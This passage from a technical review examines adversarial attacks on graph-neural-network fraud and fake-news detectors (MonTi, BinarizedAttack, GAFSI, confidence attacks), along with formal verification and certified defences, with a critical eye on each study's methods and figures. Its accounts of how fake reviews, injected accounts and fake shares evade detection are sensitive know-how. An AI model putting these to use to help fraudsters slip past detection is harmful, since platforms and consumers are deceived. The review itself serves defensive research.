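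Such a small share can still shift an average if the new neighbours have extreme features, and MonTi can choose extreme ones. Each of the 32 feature values stays within the range found on Yelp, but the combination may not be possible for a real review. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) makes the related point that research on graph attacks has overlooked systems in which the attacker's input is text.

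In an experiment on the news graph, Choi and colleagues replaced these invented features by giving each new article the features of a randomly chosen existing one, and left the rest of MonTi unchanged. CARE-GNN's misclassification rate still rose from 48.0% to 78.2%, compared with 88.8% for the full attack. With copied features, the attack did about three-quarters as much damage to CARE-GNN as the full attack and two-thirds as much to PC-GNN, but less than a fifth as much to GAGA. An attacker who can only imitate existing content is a serious threat to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, the two detectors that filter neighbours, at least when the links are unrestricted.

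The experiment also leaves out several other conditions of a real platform:

- Choi and colleagues merged Yelp's three relations into one, so CARE-GNN lost the protection of averaging each relation separately.
- The objective counts only the old reviews. A gang that needs 25 new reviews to hide five has gained little if the platform flags the new ones.
- They left out BWGNN, the strongest rival to Grad in that detector's tests, because they considered it unable to handle nodes that join after training. The reason is questionable, since its filters amount to repeated averaging over neighbours, which a platform could redo on the enlarged graph.
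- The results are labels at a fixed cut-off. They don't show whether the hidden reviews also fell below honest ones in the ranking, which would matter to a platform whose staff work down a list.

### Poisoning the links that a detector learns from

MonTi attacks after training and does not change existing links. Older work assumes an attacker who can change links anywhere in the graph before the detector is trained on it.

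In *BinarizedAttack*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021) targeted OddBall, a statistical method that isn't a GNN. OddBall counts the nodes and links in each account's immediate neighbourhood and fits a line that predicts one count from the other. It flags accounts far from the line, whose neighbours are either nearly all linked to one another or hardly linked at all. Because the line depends on the whole graph, changing links also moves the line that OddBall compares every account with.

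The best links to change are hard to find because a link either exists or doesn't, while most optimisation methods work in small steps. BinarizedAttack gives every possible link a number between 0 and 1. It rounds these numbers to 0 or 1 to measure the attack's effect, but adjusts the unrounded numbers in small steps. On samples of about 1,000 nodes from three real networks, it cut the targets' anomaly scores by up to 90%, with roughly four to nine changed links per target. In a network of Wikipedia voters, adding links lowered one user's score from 6.05 to 0.69, and deleting links lowered another's from 8.4 to 0.29.

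The team then gave the altered graphs to GAL, a GNN detector, without adapting the attack. Changing 2% of the links reduced GAL's predicted probability of fraud for the targets by about 25% in total. However, the test favoured the attacker because GAL was trained to reproduce the results of OddBall, the method the attack was designed to defeat. The graphs had no fraud labels, so the team labelled accounts with high OddBall scores as anomalous.

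In 2022 the group extended the method to GNNs. The attacker's problem has one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\mathbf{A}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\mathbf{A},\theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \mathrm{Train}(\mathbf{A}),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{A}_0-\mathbf{A}\|_1 \le b$$

$\mathbf{A}_0$ and $\mathbf{A}$ are tables of all links before and after the attack, and $b$ is the number of links the attacker may change. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ decreases as the detector makes more mistakes. Every change to the links also changes the detector's weights $\theta^*$, so a direct search would have to retrain the detector at each step.

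Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, avoid the retraining by using a simpler surrogate. They remove the non-linear steps from a two-layer GCN and replace its training objective with squared error. A formula then gives the weights directly:

$$\mathbf{W}^* = (\mathbf{Z}^{\top}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{Z} + \xi\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{Z}^{\top}\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{y}$$

$\mathbf{Z}$ contains the node features after two rounds of averaging over neighbours, and $\mathbf{y}$ contains the training labels. $\mathbf{D}$ gives the rare anomalies more weight, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\xi$ keeps the calculation stable. The attacker can now calculate how any change to the links would affect the trained model.

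The attack was designed on this surrogate and tested on six GNN detectors, including GEM, a 2018 system from Alipay. The table shows AUROCs on Cora, a graph of scientific papers.

| Links changed | GCN | GAT | FdGars | GEM | Player2vec | GraphSMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1–2% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10–15% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
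| 20–25% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The attack reduced GEM to chance level only after changing more than a fifth of the graph's links (over 1,100). Changes of 1–2%, closer to what a group of accounts might manage, had little effect on most of the detectors. The anomalies were also artificial, made by picking random papers and linking them all to one another, so the experiment tests whether a detector can still find planted cliques. Each test set probably contained only about 15 anomalies, so score differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

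The attacker in both studies knows the whole graph and can change any link in it by tampering with the data as the platform collects it. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) criticises this approach because changes across the whole graph can easily set off alarms.

Researchers also disagree about how much poisoning matters. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) calls it more damaging than evasion, while Choi and colleagues consider it impractical because training data are so large. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two on general-purpose GNNs, using the standard Nettack attack with one change per target. On Citeseer, another citation graph, poisoning had a higher average success rate than evasion (34.8% versus 26.1%). On PubMed, a graph of medical papers,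 the rates were nearly the same (30.1% for poisoning and 31.0% for evasion).

### Fake shares that work against several kinds of graph

*A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* presents an attack called GAFSI that adds records instead of links, because an outsider may not know how a platform turns its records into a graph. Accounts the attacker controls share posts about a news story, and each detector then builds its own graph from the platform's records, including the added ones.

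GAFSI uses surrogate models to pick the accounts whose past posts should shift the story's score most. It also uses them to decide whether each account shares the story itself or somebody else's post about it, and which existing post's text to copy into each new post. Copying existing text avoids features that no real post could have. The attack adds as many posts as there were people who originally shared the story.

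The table shows the percentage of fake stories that detectors labelled real, before and after the attack. The stories come from two fact-checking collections, Politifact and GossipCop.

| Detector | Graph | Politifact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Users linked to stories | 20% → 100% | 2% → 57% |
| GAT | Users linked to stories | 21% → 70% | 4% → 23% |
| DECOR-GCN | Stories linked by common sharers | 18% → 92% | 7% → 78% |
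| UPFD-GCN | Tree of shares for each story | 26% → 98% | 2% → 85% |
| BiGCN | Tree of shares, with post text | 21% → 91% | 4% → 63% |

The attack also raised the share of real Politifact stories that BiGCN labelled fake from 10% to 92%, so somebody could use it to discredit accurate reporting.

Attacks designed for a single type of graph transferred poorly. Against UPFD-GCN on GossipCop, the 2023 attack by Wang, Dou and colleagues succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 85% for GAFSI. But the comparison put the older attacks at a disadvantage. They choose users but not posts, so in the GAFSI experiments those users shared a randomly chosen post about the story. When the accounts GAFSI chose did the same, its success rate against UPFD-GCN on GossipCop fell from 84% to 39%, averaged over both kinds of news. When they shared the story instead, it was 82%. Choosing which post to share therefore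 added little for this detector, and much of GAFSI's lead over the older attacks probably came from the randomly chosen posts.

The budget is also generous, since it doubles the number of shares. The attack succeeded less often on stories with more original sharers, even though their budgets were larger. For a popular story, the attacker would need hundreds of accounts with suitable histories, and the experiment does not account for the cost of obtaining them.

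### Lowering a detector's confidence without changing its label

A fraudster may benefit from a lower fraud score even if the label stays the same. A platform might automatically remove accounts that score above 95% and send the rest to staff, who can't check them all. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, describe a hypothetical fraudster whose score drops from 99% to 60% after linking to a mixture of honest and fraudulent users. Their experiments use no fraud data.

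The attack changes links at one node, aiming to make the model assign equal probability to every class, and keeps only changes that preserve the predicted label. The attacker has full access to the model, a plain GCN, and may change up to five links. Over 100 target nodes, the attack lowered the model's confidence in its prediction by 0.36 on average. Random changes to the same nodes' links lowered it by 0.24, so about two-thirds of the effect needed no optimisation.

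The team measured the wider damage by expected calibration error (ECE), which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|S_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(S_m) - \mathrm{conf}(S_m)\big|$$

The predictions fall into groups $S_m$ with similar confidence, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. For each group, $\mathrm{acc}(S_m)$ is the share of correct predictions and $\mathrm{conf}(S_m)$ is the average confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an error of 0.

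Dang and colleagues also derive the worst-case calibration error. With two classes, as in fraud detection, an attack that pushes all confidence down to one half gives an error of accuracy minus 0.5, or 0.40 for a detector with 90% accuracy. For an attack that pushes all confidence up to 1, they give an error of 0.5 whatever the accuracy. This can't be right, because a detector that is always correct and always certain has no calibration error. Their proof counts correct predictions for other classes where its own definition requires nodes that truly belong to the class in question. With that corrected, the worst case for this second attack with two classes is one minus the accuracy, or 0.10 for the same detector.

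They argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks, but after the correction, accuracy protects against the attack that raises confidence. Their measurements fit the corrected version better, since that attack increased the error only slightly in most tests, for example from 0.045 to 0.070 on Cora with one standard calibration method.

The number of links per node again matters a lot. Under the attack that lowers confidence, calibration error across nine calibration methods ranged from 0.07 to 0.16 on PubMed but never exceeded 0.012 on Reddit. PubMed papers have four or five links on average, while Reddit posts have hundreds, so changing five links has little effect on Reddit. Fraud graphs like Yelp's are closer to Reddit's in links per node, although one review on Yelp can add far more than five links.

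### Few attacks on the Amazon and Reddit fraud graphs

Researchers seem to have published very few optimised attacks on GNN detectors that use the Amazon or Reddit fraud graph. Some studies use different graphs that are also called Amazon or Reddit but have no fraud labels. *The Confidence Trap* uses the Reddit graph of posts, and MonTi's only Amazon test uses the co-purchase graph. In that test, adding one product with a single link raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 20.3% to 96.4%.

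Bayram and Cordy attacked the graph of banned Reddit users with full knowledge of their detector, but the detector isn't a GNN. Other optimised attacks on graph anomaly detectors come from distant fields. For instance, the attack in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) alters sensor readings and leaves the links unchanged.

Any prediction for the two fraud graphs is therefore an inference. On Amazon, the features alone are nearly enough to reproduce the labels, and an attacker who only adds nodes can't change the features of existing accounts. A detector that relied mainly on an account's own features could resist MonTi there, while one that merges those features with the neighbours' might not. The attack budget would also need careful thought, because MonTi's Yelp settings would allow each new Amazon account up to 368 links, enough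 to connect it to 3% of all users. On Reddit, detectors already perform poorly, so an attack could not reduce their performance much.

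## What formal verification proves about small changes

An attack experiment gives only a lower bound on the damage, because an attack that fails may have been a weak one. Formal verification tries to prove that, for one trained detector, one account and one attack budget, no permitted change can flip the account's label.

Trying every change is rarely possible. An average review in the merged Yelp graph has about 167 links, and there are about 3.5 quadrillion ways to remove ten of them. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) show in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

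Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no permitted change flips the label or finds one that does. An approximate verifier replaces parts of the network with looser conditions. It is usually faster and its proofs are valid, but when it finds no proof, the question stays open. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) built an approximate verifier in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*. It also handles features attached to links, which in a fraud graph could be payment amounts, but it keeps the links themselves fixed. They tested it on power grids and protein graphs.

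### The changes that GNNev permits

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues at the University of Oxford (not the Alipay team) released GNNev, an exact verifier, and ran it on the Amazon and Yelp fraud graphs. It needs a precise list of what the attacker may do. Let $E$ be the links in the original graph, $\tilde{E}$ the links after the attack, and $F$ the fragile links, the only ones that the attacker may remove or add. Then

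$$E\setminus F \subseteq \tilde{E} \subseteq E\cup F, \qquad |E\setminus\tilde{E}| + |\tilde{E}\setminus E| \le \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total budget, and each node also has a budget of its own. For features, the user of the verifier sets a lowest and a highest value for every attribute of every node:

$$\epsilon^{l}_{v,i} \le \tilde{x}_{v,i} \le \epsilon^{u}_{v,i}$$

A detector is robust for a node if it gives that node the same label on every graph that meets these conditions. All of these graphs have the same set of nodes, so GNNev doesn't cover attacks that inject new nodes, such as MonTi.

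### Turning the detector into constraints

GNNev writes the whole detector as a list of conditions in which the attacker's choices are unknowns. Each fragile link from $u$ to $v$ gets a variable $p_{uv}$, which is 1 if the attacker changes the link and 0 otherwise. The contribution $a_{uv}$ of neighbour $u$ then depends on that variable:

$$a_{uv} = \begin{cases} (1-p_{uv})\,h_u & \text{if the link exists}\\ p_{uv}\,h_u & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

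With sum aggregation, the message $v$ receives is the total of these contributions. With mean aggregation, the message $m_v$ must satisfy $n_v m_v = \sum_u a_{uv}$, where $n_v$ is the number of links after the attack. Because both $n_v$ and $m_v$ are unknown, this condition is harder to solve than a plain sum. Earlier exact verifiers handled only sums.

Further conditions describe the learned weights and the non-linear steps. The last one requires the other class to score at least as high as the current one, which is the attacker's goal. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. Any solution is a working attack, with specific links and feature values. If there is no solution, no attack exists within the budget.

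The number of variables grows quickly. For an Amazon user with 200 nodes within three steps, Liu and colleagues' formula allows up to 40,000 yes-or-no variables and about 18 million numerical ones.

### Bounds on a mean

The solver runs much faster when it is given upper and lower bounds on each unknown in advance. GNNev computes these bounds layer by layer, and Liu and colleagues illustrate the step with five neighbours and a budget of one link change. The first neighbour has a fixed link and a value between 0 and 1. The next two have removable links, with values between 2 and 3 for one and between 3 and 5 for the other. The last two are not yet linked but could be, with values between −3 and 4 for one and between −2 and 2 for the other.

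| Change | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67 | (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.00 |
| Remove the second neighbour | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.50 | (1 + 5)/2 = 3.00 |
| Remove the third | (0 + 2)/2 = 1.00 | (1 + 3)/2 = 2.00 |
| Add the fourth | (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.50 | (1 + 3 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.25 |
| Add the fifth | (0 + 2 + 3 − 2)/4 = 0.75 | (1 + 3 + 5 + 2)/4 = 2.75 |

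The mean must therefore lie between 0.50 and 3.25. A simpler method that ignores the budget gives −1.67 to 3.33. Reaching the lower end would take four changes (removing both removable neighbours and adding both new ones), and reaching the upper end would take two. If a detector flagged an account whenever this mean was above 0, the tighter bounds would prove that a single change can't clear the account, but the looser bounds would not.

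These bounds are the best possible for one aggregation step, but they get looser over several layers because each layer's ranges are computed from those of the layer before. On Yelp, with mean aggregation and one permitted removal, the average width of a range was 0.09 after the first layer, 0.38 after the second and 12.45 after the third. Without the tightening, the average width after the third layer would have been 34.62. With sum aggregation, the width reached 712 even with the tightening, and so Liu and colleagues found that networks using sums were slower to verify on the fraud graphs than on citation graphs.

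### Solving one layer at a time

GNNev starts by giving the solver only the last layer and the attacker's goal, and lets the outputs of the earlier layers take any value within their bounds. This gives the attacker more freedom than the real network would. If the attacker still can't flip the label, no attack on the real network can either, and the verification stops.

If the relaxed attacker succeeds, the result is inconclusive, because the solution may use values that the earlier layers could never produce. GNNev then adds the conditions for the preceding layer and solves the problem again, reusing what the solver has already derived. A solution counts as a real attack only once the conditions for the first layer are included.

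Starting with the last layer saves time because that layer involves only the account and its direct neighbours, while the first involves everything within three steps. On the citation graph CiteSeer with mean aggregation, this order was faster than solving the whole problem at once for 82% of the papers that turned out to be robust.

### Which accounts the fraud tests covered

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer GraphSAGE models with mean, sum or maximum aggregation. Each model used a single relation: same-product for Amazon (about 29 links per user) and same-user for Yelp. They did not test detectors designed to resist camouflage, because GNNev supports only GraphSAGE layers.

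The mean-based model correctly classified 97.6% of Amazon's test users and 80.5% of Yelp's test reviews. Labelling every Yelp review honest would have been correct about 90% of the time. Yelp's low accuracy is a normal result of training on equal numbers of spam and honest reviews, but it means the Yelp model raises many false alarms.

They verified 1,000 nodes from each dataset, all of which the model had classified correctly and which had between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. They aimed for 500 of each class and filled any shortfall from the other class. The upper limit probably excludes most Amazon users, because someone with 29 links will usually have far more than 200 people within three steps. The lower limit excludes the 82% of Yelp's rejected reviews whose accounts had no other review in the dataset.

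### Flipping a label with one attribute

In the attribute tests, the links stayed fixed and one attribute at a time could take any value between the lowest and the highest in the dataset. With mean aggregation, changing the most sensitive attribute could flip the label in 75.8% of cases. On Yelp, 13 of the 32 attributes could each flip the labels of about half of the nodes.

The permitted range is so wide that, if an attribute counted a user's reviews, a new user's count could rise to match the most active reviewer's. GNNev also gives every node within three steps its own range, but Liu and colleagues don't state whether the neighbours' values could change too. If they could, some of these flips need coordinated changes by dozens of other users.

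One test was closer to what a fraudster could do. It varied only username length, which is one of Amazon's 25 attributes and something most people can change. For 29.1% of the sampled users, GNNev found a length from 1 to 10 that flipped the prediction. Username length is a poor reason to trust or suspect anyone, so a platform that got this result could drop the attribute. An ordinary attack could have exposed the same weakness, but only an exact verifier could also prove that no length in that range would flip the prediction for the other 70.9%.

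The percentages count flips in both directions, from fraud to honest and from honest to fraud. A fraudster wants only the first, though the second would matter to someone trying to get a competitor flagged. If half of the 1,000 Amazon users were fraudsters, 291 flips could mean that anywhere from none to 58% of them can escape detection through their username. The example that Liu and colleagues illustrate is an escape, so the share isn't zero. The verifier already determines the direction of every flip, so reporting the two counts separately would show how many fraudsters can escape.

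### Flipping a label with a few links

Liu and colleagues tested link removals and additions separately. Mean aggregation was the weakest of the three on Amazon in both tests, which is consistent with how much one link can shift an average over few neighbours. They do not report the same weakness for Yelp. Across all their datasets, most nodes that changed from robust to not robust did so by the third link change.

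For additions, the verification let an attacker add only one link into each node, picked at random from the absent links. An Amazon user could therefore gain a link from only one particular stranger out of more than 11,900. A prediction that flips under this limit shows a real weakness, but a verdict of "robust" is weak evidence of safety, because a fraudster would choose the stranger. Allowing a larger choice of links makes verification much slower.

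On Yelp, the tested changes don't match anything a reviewer can do. A reviewer can add or delete a whole review, but can't remove a same-user link while keeping both reviews, or add one between reviews by different people.

The method could probably accommodate this, because a solver accepts extra conditions. One variable could represent "this account reviews that product" and switch on all 200 resulting links together. The budget would then count reviews, as it would on a platform. Liu and colleagues did not try this, nor did they combine link and attribute changes, although GNNev supports that combination.

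### A faster verifier, and a bug in an older one

Lu and colleagues' verifier, RobLight, runs a quick check instead of using a general-purpose solver. The check returns "an attack exists", "no attack exists" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", RobLight picks one fragile link and runs the check both with and without it. On the citation graph Cora, with four-layer networks and mean aggregation, it finished all 10,832 tasks in an average of 0.11 seconds. GNNev finished 7,473 within the five-minute limit, averaging 24 seconds on those.

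RobLight handles only link changes, and Lu and colleagues did not test it on fraud data. It is fast enough to find the exact number of link removals that each node can withstand. On the Cora citation network, no number of removals could change the predicted label of 53% of the papers. Of the rest, 86% flipped after three removals or fewer. Papers in this version of Cora receive two links on average, so three removals often leave a paper with no neighbours.

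Verifiers can be wrong. Lu and colleagues left out one version of SCIP-MPNN, an earlier exact verifier, because a known bug can make it report that no attack exists when one does. Liu and colleagues had used that version as their speed baseline. The bug doesn't affect GNNev's fraud results. Liu and colleagues also point out that RobLight, unlike verifiers built on general-purpose solvers, can't produce a certificate for other software to check.

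### Smoothing: voting over random graphs

Verification tests a detector as it is, whereas a certified defence changes the detector so that its predictions come with a guarantee. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which works with any GNN. To classify a node, the method makes 10,000 randomly altered copies of the graph. In each copy, every possible link between that node and another has a 0.3 probability of being switched, which adds the link if it was absent and removes it if it was present. The detector labels the node in every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

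The guarantee works because one changed link makes any random copy at most 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely as before. Suppose 90% of the copies give the label "fraud" and 10% "honest". After one changed link, the honest share can be at most 23%, so "fraud" still wins. After two, it can reach 50%, and the guarantee no longer holds. Wang and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the detector. They estimate the shares from samples, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

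On Cora, the smoothed detector had a certified accuracy of 0.55 against 5 changed links and 0.49 against 15. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the detector labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly. The noise removes information from the graph, because it gives each of Cora's 2,708 papers about 800 random neighbours alongside its handful of real ones. With a switching probability of one half, the graph carries no information, and Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy then stays the same for any number of changed links, because the detector no longer uses the links.

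In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) use separate probabilities for adding and removing links, which suits graphs where most possible links are absent. They name fake-news detectors as a likely target of attacks and call certificates "by definition unbreakable", but this is true only within the certified budget.

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, certify a group of nodes together. An attacker who must spread a fixed number of new nodes over many targets can't attack every target at full strength. With injected nodes equal to 5% of the Citeseer graph, the collective method guaranteed 81.2% of nodes, while certifying each node separately guaranteed none. Collective certification is closer to what a platform needs against a gang, because the platform cares how many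 members escape detection in total.

### Voting over pieces of the graph

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) provides a guarantee without random noise. It divides the links among a fixed number of subgraphs, using a hash function that always sends the same link to the same subgraph. The detector labels the node once in each subgraph, and the label with the most votes wins. Changing one link affects one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning label has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up has $c_b$, no attack that changes fewer than about $(c_a - c_b)/2$ links can overturn the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

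With 100 subgraphs and a vote of 80 to 20 for "fraud", 30 changed votes would produce a tie. Li and Wang break ties in favor of the lower-numbered class, here "honest", so the guarantee covers 29 changes.

A second version of the method suits platform graphs better. It splits each link into two directions and puts all of an account's outgoing links in the same subgraph. A new account then changes at most one vote, however many links it creates, so MonTi's average of 25 new Yelp reviews would count as 25 changes instead of more than 2,000. But a fraudster's own review of a popular product counts as 200 link changes, because it brings in messages from 200 existing accounts, which sit in many different subgraphs.

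Li and Wang state that changing one account's features alters at most one vote, but their proof shows this only for votes on other accounts. An account's own features appear in every subgraph, so a fraudster who edits the profile being judged could change every vote on it.

Splitting the graph also spreads rare evidence across subgraphs. Account A in the worked example at the start had two suspicious device links. With the weights used there and 100 subgraphs, at most two subgraphs would contain such a link, so the detector would label A honest by at least 98 votes to 2. The method would then guarantee that dozens of changes could not alter this wrong label.

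Li and Wang certified about 70% of nodes against 200 changes on standard graphs. On a co-purchase graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.68 and the time to classify the test set rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds. Li and Wang mention fake accounts and fake reviewers as applications, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested on a graph with fraud labels.

Their guarantee also assumes clean training data. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives exact worst-case results for tampered training labels, but only for very wide networks.

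A test on fraud graphs would need a different measure, because certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, gives a high score to a detector that labels everyone honest. The useful measure is certified recall, the share of fraudsters that the detector provably still flags after small changes, together with the number of honest users it flags.

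## What evasion does to ratings and revenue

Recall gives every fake review the same weight, but on Yelp a review by an "elite" member, someone Yelp recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews, can influence customers more than one from a new account. A detector can therefore catch most fakes and still leave a business with an inflated rating. In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed a detector called Nash-Detect to limit the money that fake reviews bring in, rather than the number it misses.

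### From stars to revenue

They estimate the revenue of a business $v$ as

$$f(v;\mathcal{R}) = \beta_0\big(g(\mathcal{R}(v)) - g(\mathcal{R})\big) + \beta_1\, g(\mathcal{R}_E(v)) + \alpha$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all reviews on the platform, $\mathcal{R}(v)$ is the set of reviews of $v$, and $\mathcal{R}_E(v)$ is the set of reviews of $v$ by elite accounts. The function $g$ computes the average star rating. The constants are $\beta_0 = 0.035$, $\beta_1 = 0.036$ and $\alpha = 1$. Since $\alpha$ is the baseline revenue, a rise of 0.01 in $f$ means extra revenue equal to 1% of the baseline.

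The harm done by a spam campaign, which the team calls its practical effect, is the change in $f$ that remains after moderators have removed the fakes they found:

$$\mathrm{PE}(v) = \beta_0\,\Delta g(\mathcal{R}(v)) + \beta_1\,\Delta g(\mathcal{R}_E(v))$$

The constants come from Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), which combined Yelp ratings with tax records of restaurants in Washington State. Yelp displays rounded averages, so Luca could use the jumps at the rounding thresholds to isolate the rating's effect on revenue. One more star raised revenue by 5–9%. In the formula, one more star on both averages adds 0.071, or 7.1%, which is within that range.

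Suppose a restaurant has 100 reviews averaging 3.5 stars. Ten of them are by elite members, and those ten also average 3.5. A spammer adds 100 five-star reviews, 95 from new accounts and five from elite accounts. The table compares two detectors that each fill a queue for moderators.

| Fakes removed | Recall | Overall average | Elite average | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.25 | 4.0 | 4.43% |
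| All 95 from new accounts | 95% | 3.57 | 4.0 | 2.05% |
| All 5 from elite accounts and 45 from new ones | 50% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.75% |

The detector with 95% recall prevents 54% of the harm, while the one with 50% recall prevents 60% and gives moderators about half as many reviews to check. Dou, Ma and colleagues see this as a weakness of the whole process, because a lot of obvious spam can use up the moderators' time while a few influential reviews stay online.

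The formula gives only a rough estimate of real revenue. Luca found that ratings did not affect chain restaurants and that customers respond more when a rating is based on more reviews, but the formula does not account for either finding. It also assigns value to a rise from 3.5 to 3.57 stars, which may not change the rating Yelp displays.

### Spammer against detector

Nash-Detect learns by playing a game against a simulated spammer who wants to promote certain businesses. The spammer mixes five strategies. Four of them use elite accounts and differ in how they choose the account for the next review:

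| Strategy | Accounts | Choice of account |
|---|---|---|
| IncBP | Elite | Least suspicious after suspicion has spread along the graph's links |
| IncDS | Elite | Least involved in a dense block of accounts and businesses |
| IncPR | Elite | Least suspicious in behaviour, ignoring links |
| Random | Elite | At random |
| Singleton | New | Each account posts one review |

The defender combines five existing detectors. GANG and SpEagle spread suspicion between linked accounts and businesses, fBox looks for small attacks with a matrix method, Fraudar searches for dense blocks, and Prior scores behaviour alone. Each gives review $r$ a score $d_l(r)$ between 0 and 1, and the combined probability that it is fake is

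$$P(\text{fake}\mid r) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{5} q_l\, d_l(r)\Big)$$

The spammer chooses the proportions $\mathbf{p}$ of the strategies to maximise the total harm, and the defender chooses the weights $\mathbf{q}$ to minimise it:

$$\min_{\mathbf{q}}\max_{\mathbf{p}} \sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_T} \max\{0,\ \mathrm{PE}(v;\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})\}$$

where $\mathcal{V}_T$ is the set of targeted businesses. In each round, the spammer draws a strategy for every target and posts the reviews. The defender ranks all reviews on the platform and removes the fakes among the top 1%. The spammer then shifts towards the strategies that earned the most. The defender assigns each missed fake a cost,

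$$C(v,r) = \frac{\beta_0\,\Delta g(\mathcal{R}(v))}{Z_1} + \mathbb{1}[r \text{ is elite}]\,\frac{\beta_1\,\Delta g(\mathcal{R}_E(v))}{Z_2}$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the numbers of non-elite and elite fakes posted about $v$. In the restaurant example without any removals, a missed elite review costs 0.0039 and a missed review from a new account 0.0003. The defender changes its weights so that the expensive misses would have scored higher. It does not count the cost of checking honest reviews, since the team assumes that moderators recognise these and leave them alone.

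After 50 rounds, the detectors' weights had settled, lower for fBox and higher for Fraudar, which is good at spotting elite accounts that review the same targets. The spammer had largely given up Singleton but kept shifting among the four elite strategies. The team describes the result as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, but doesn't prove that it is the game's only one.

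### Results on three Yelp collections

The experiments used YelpChi, the source of the Yelp graph, and two larger datasets. The team first removed all accounts labelled as spammers, along with their reviews. They couldn't obtain Yelp's elite list, so they counted accounts with more than ten reviews as elite.

| | YelpChi | YelpNYC | YelpZip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews before the removals | 67,395 | 359,052 | 608,598 |
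| Elite accounts the spammer controls | 100 | 400 | 700 |
| Targeted businesses | 30 | 120 | 600 |
| Fake reviews | 450 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Reviews in the top 1%, at most | 680 | 3,610 | 6,180 |

Even a perfect ranking would miss about a third of the fakes on YelpZip, because the queue is too short to hold them all, but it could probably have caught every fake on YelpChi.

The next table gives the practical effect on YelpChi of a single strategy against a single detector. Values near 4.9 must be totals over the 30 targets, because the formula can't produce a change that large for one business.

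| Strategy | GANG | SpEagle | fBox | Fraudar | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IncBP | 4.89 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 1.42 | 4.91 |
| IncDS | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| IncPR | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.07 | 4.91 |
| Random | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Singleton | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Every detector failed against at least one strategy, and only Fraudar substantially reduced the effect of any elite strategy. Prior started at a disadvantage because the team gave the spammer the 100 elite accounts that Prior rated least suspicious.

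The same 450 fake reviews did about eight times as much harm from elite accounts as from new ones. This gap looks too large to be realistic. It is 4.3 over 30 businesses, or 0.144 each, which with $\beta_1 = 0.036$ requires the average elite rating to rise by four stars. On a one-to-five scale, nearly every target would have had to start with an elite average of one star. More likely, the calculation gives a business with no elite reviews an elite average of zero, so its first five-star elite review adds five stars, or 18% of baseline revenue. If so, much of the measured harm comes from how the formula handles missing data.

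This would also help explain the main finding about recall. When all five strategies attacked together, raising the recall of GANG, SpEagle, fBox or Prior from 0 to 0.8 reduced the practical effect only slightly on all three collections. If a business has no other elite reviews, its elite average is 5 whether one five-star elite review survives or fifteen do, so catching fourteen of the fifteen would prevent almost none of the elite part of the harm. An average that includes other reviews shows a milder version of this, because each further five-star review raises it less than the one before. A weak link between recall and harm is therefore plausible in general, as the restaurant example shows, but it is doubtful that the link is as weak as these experiments suggest.

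In the final test, the spammer used new accounts against the same targets. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, Nash-Detect allowed less harm on average than any single detector or an equal mix of all five. Fraudar did better on YelpZip because more of the test accounts there had over 100 reviews and formed dense blocks that it could easily find. The team shows these results in charts without exact values.

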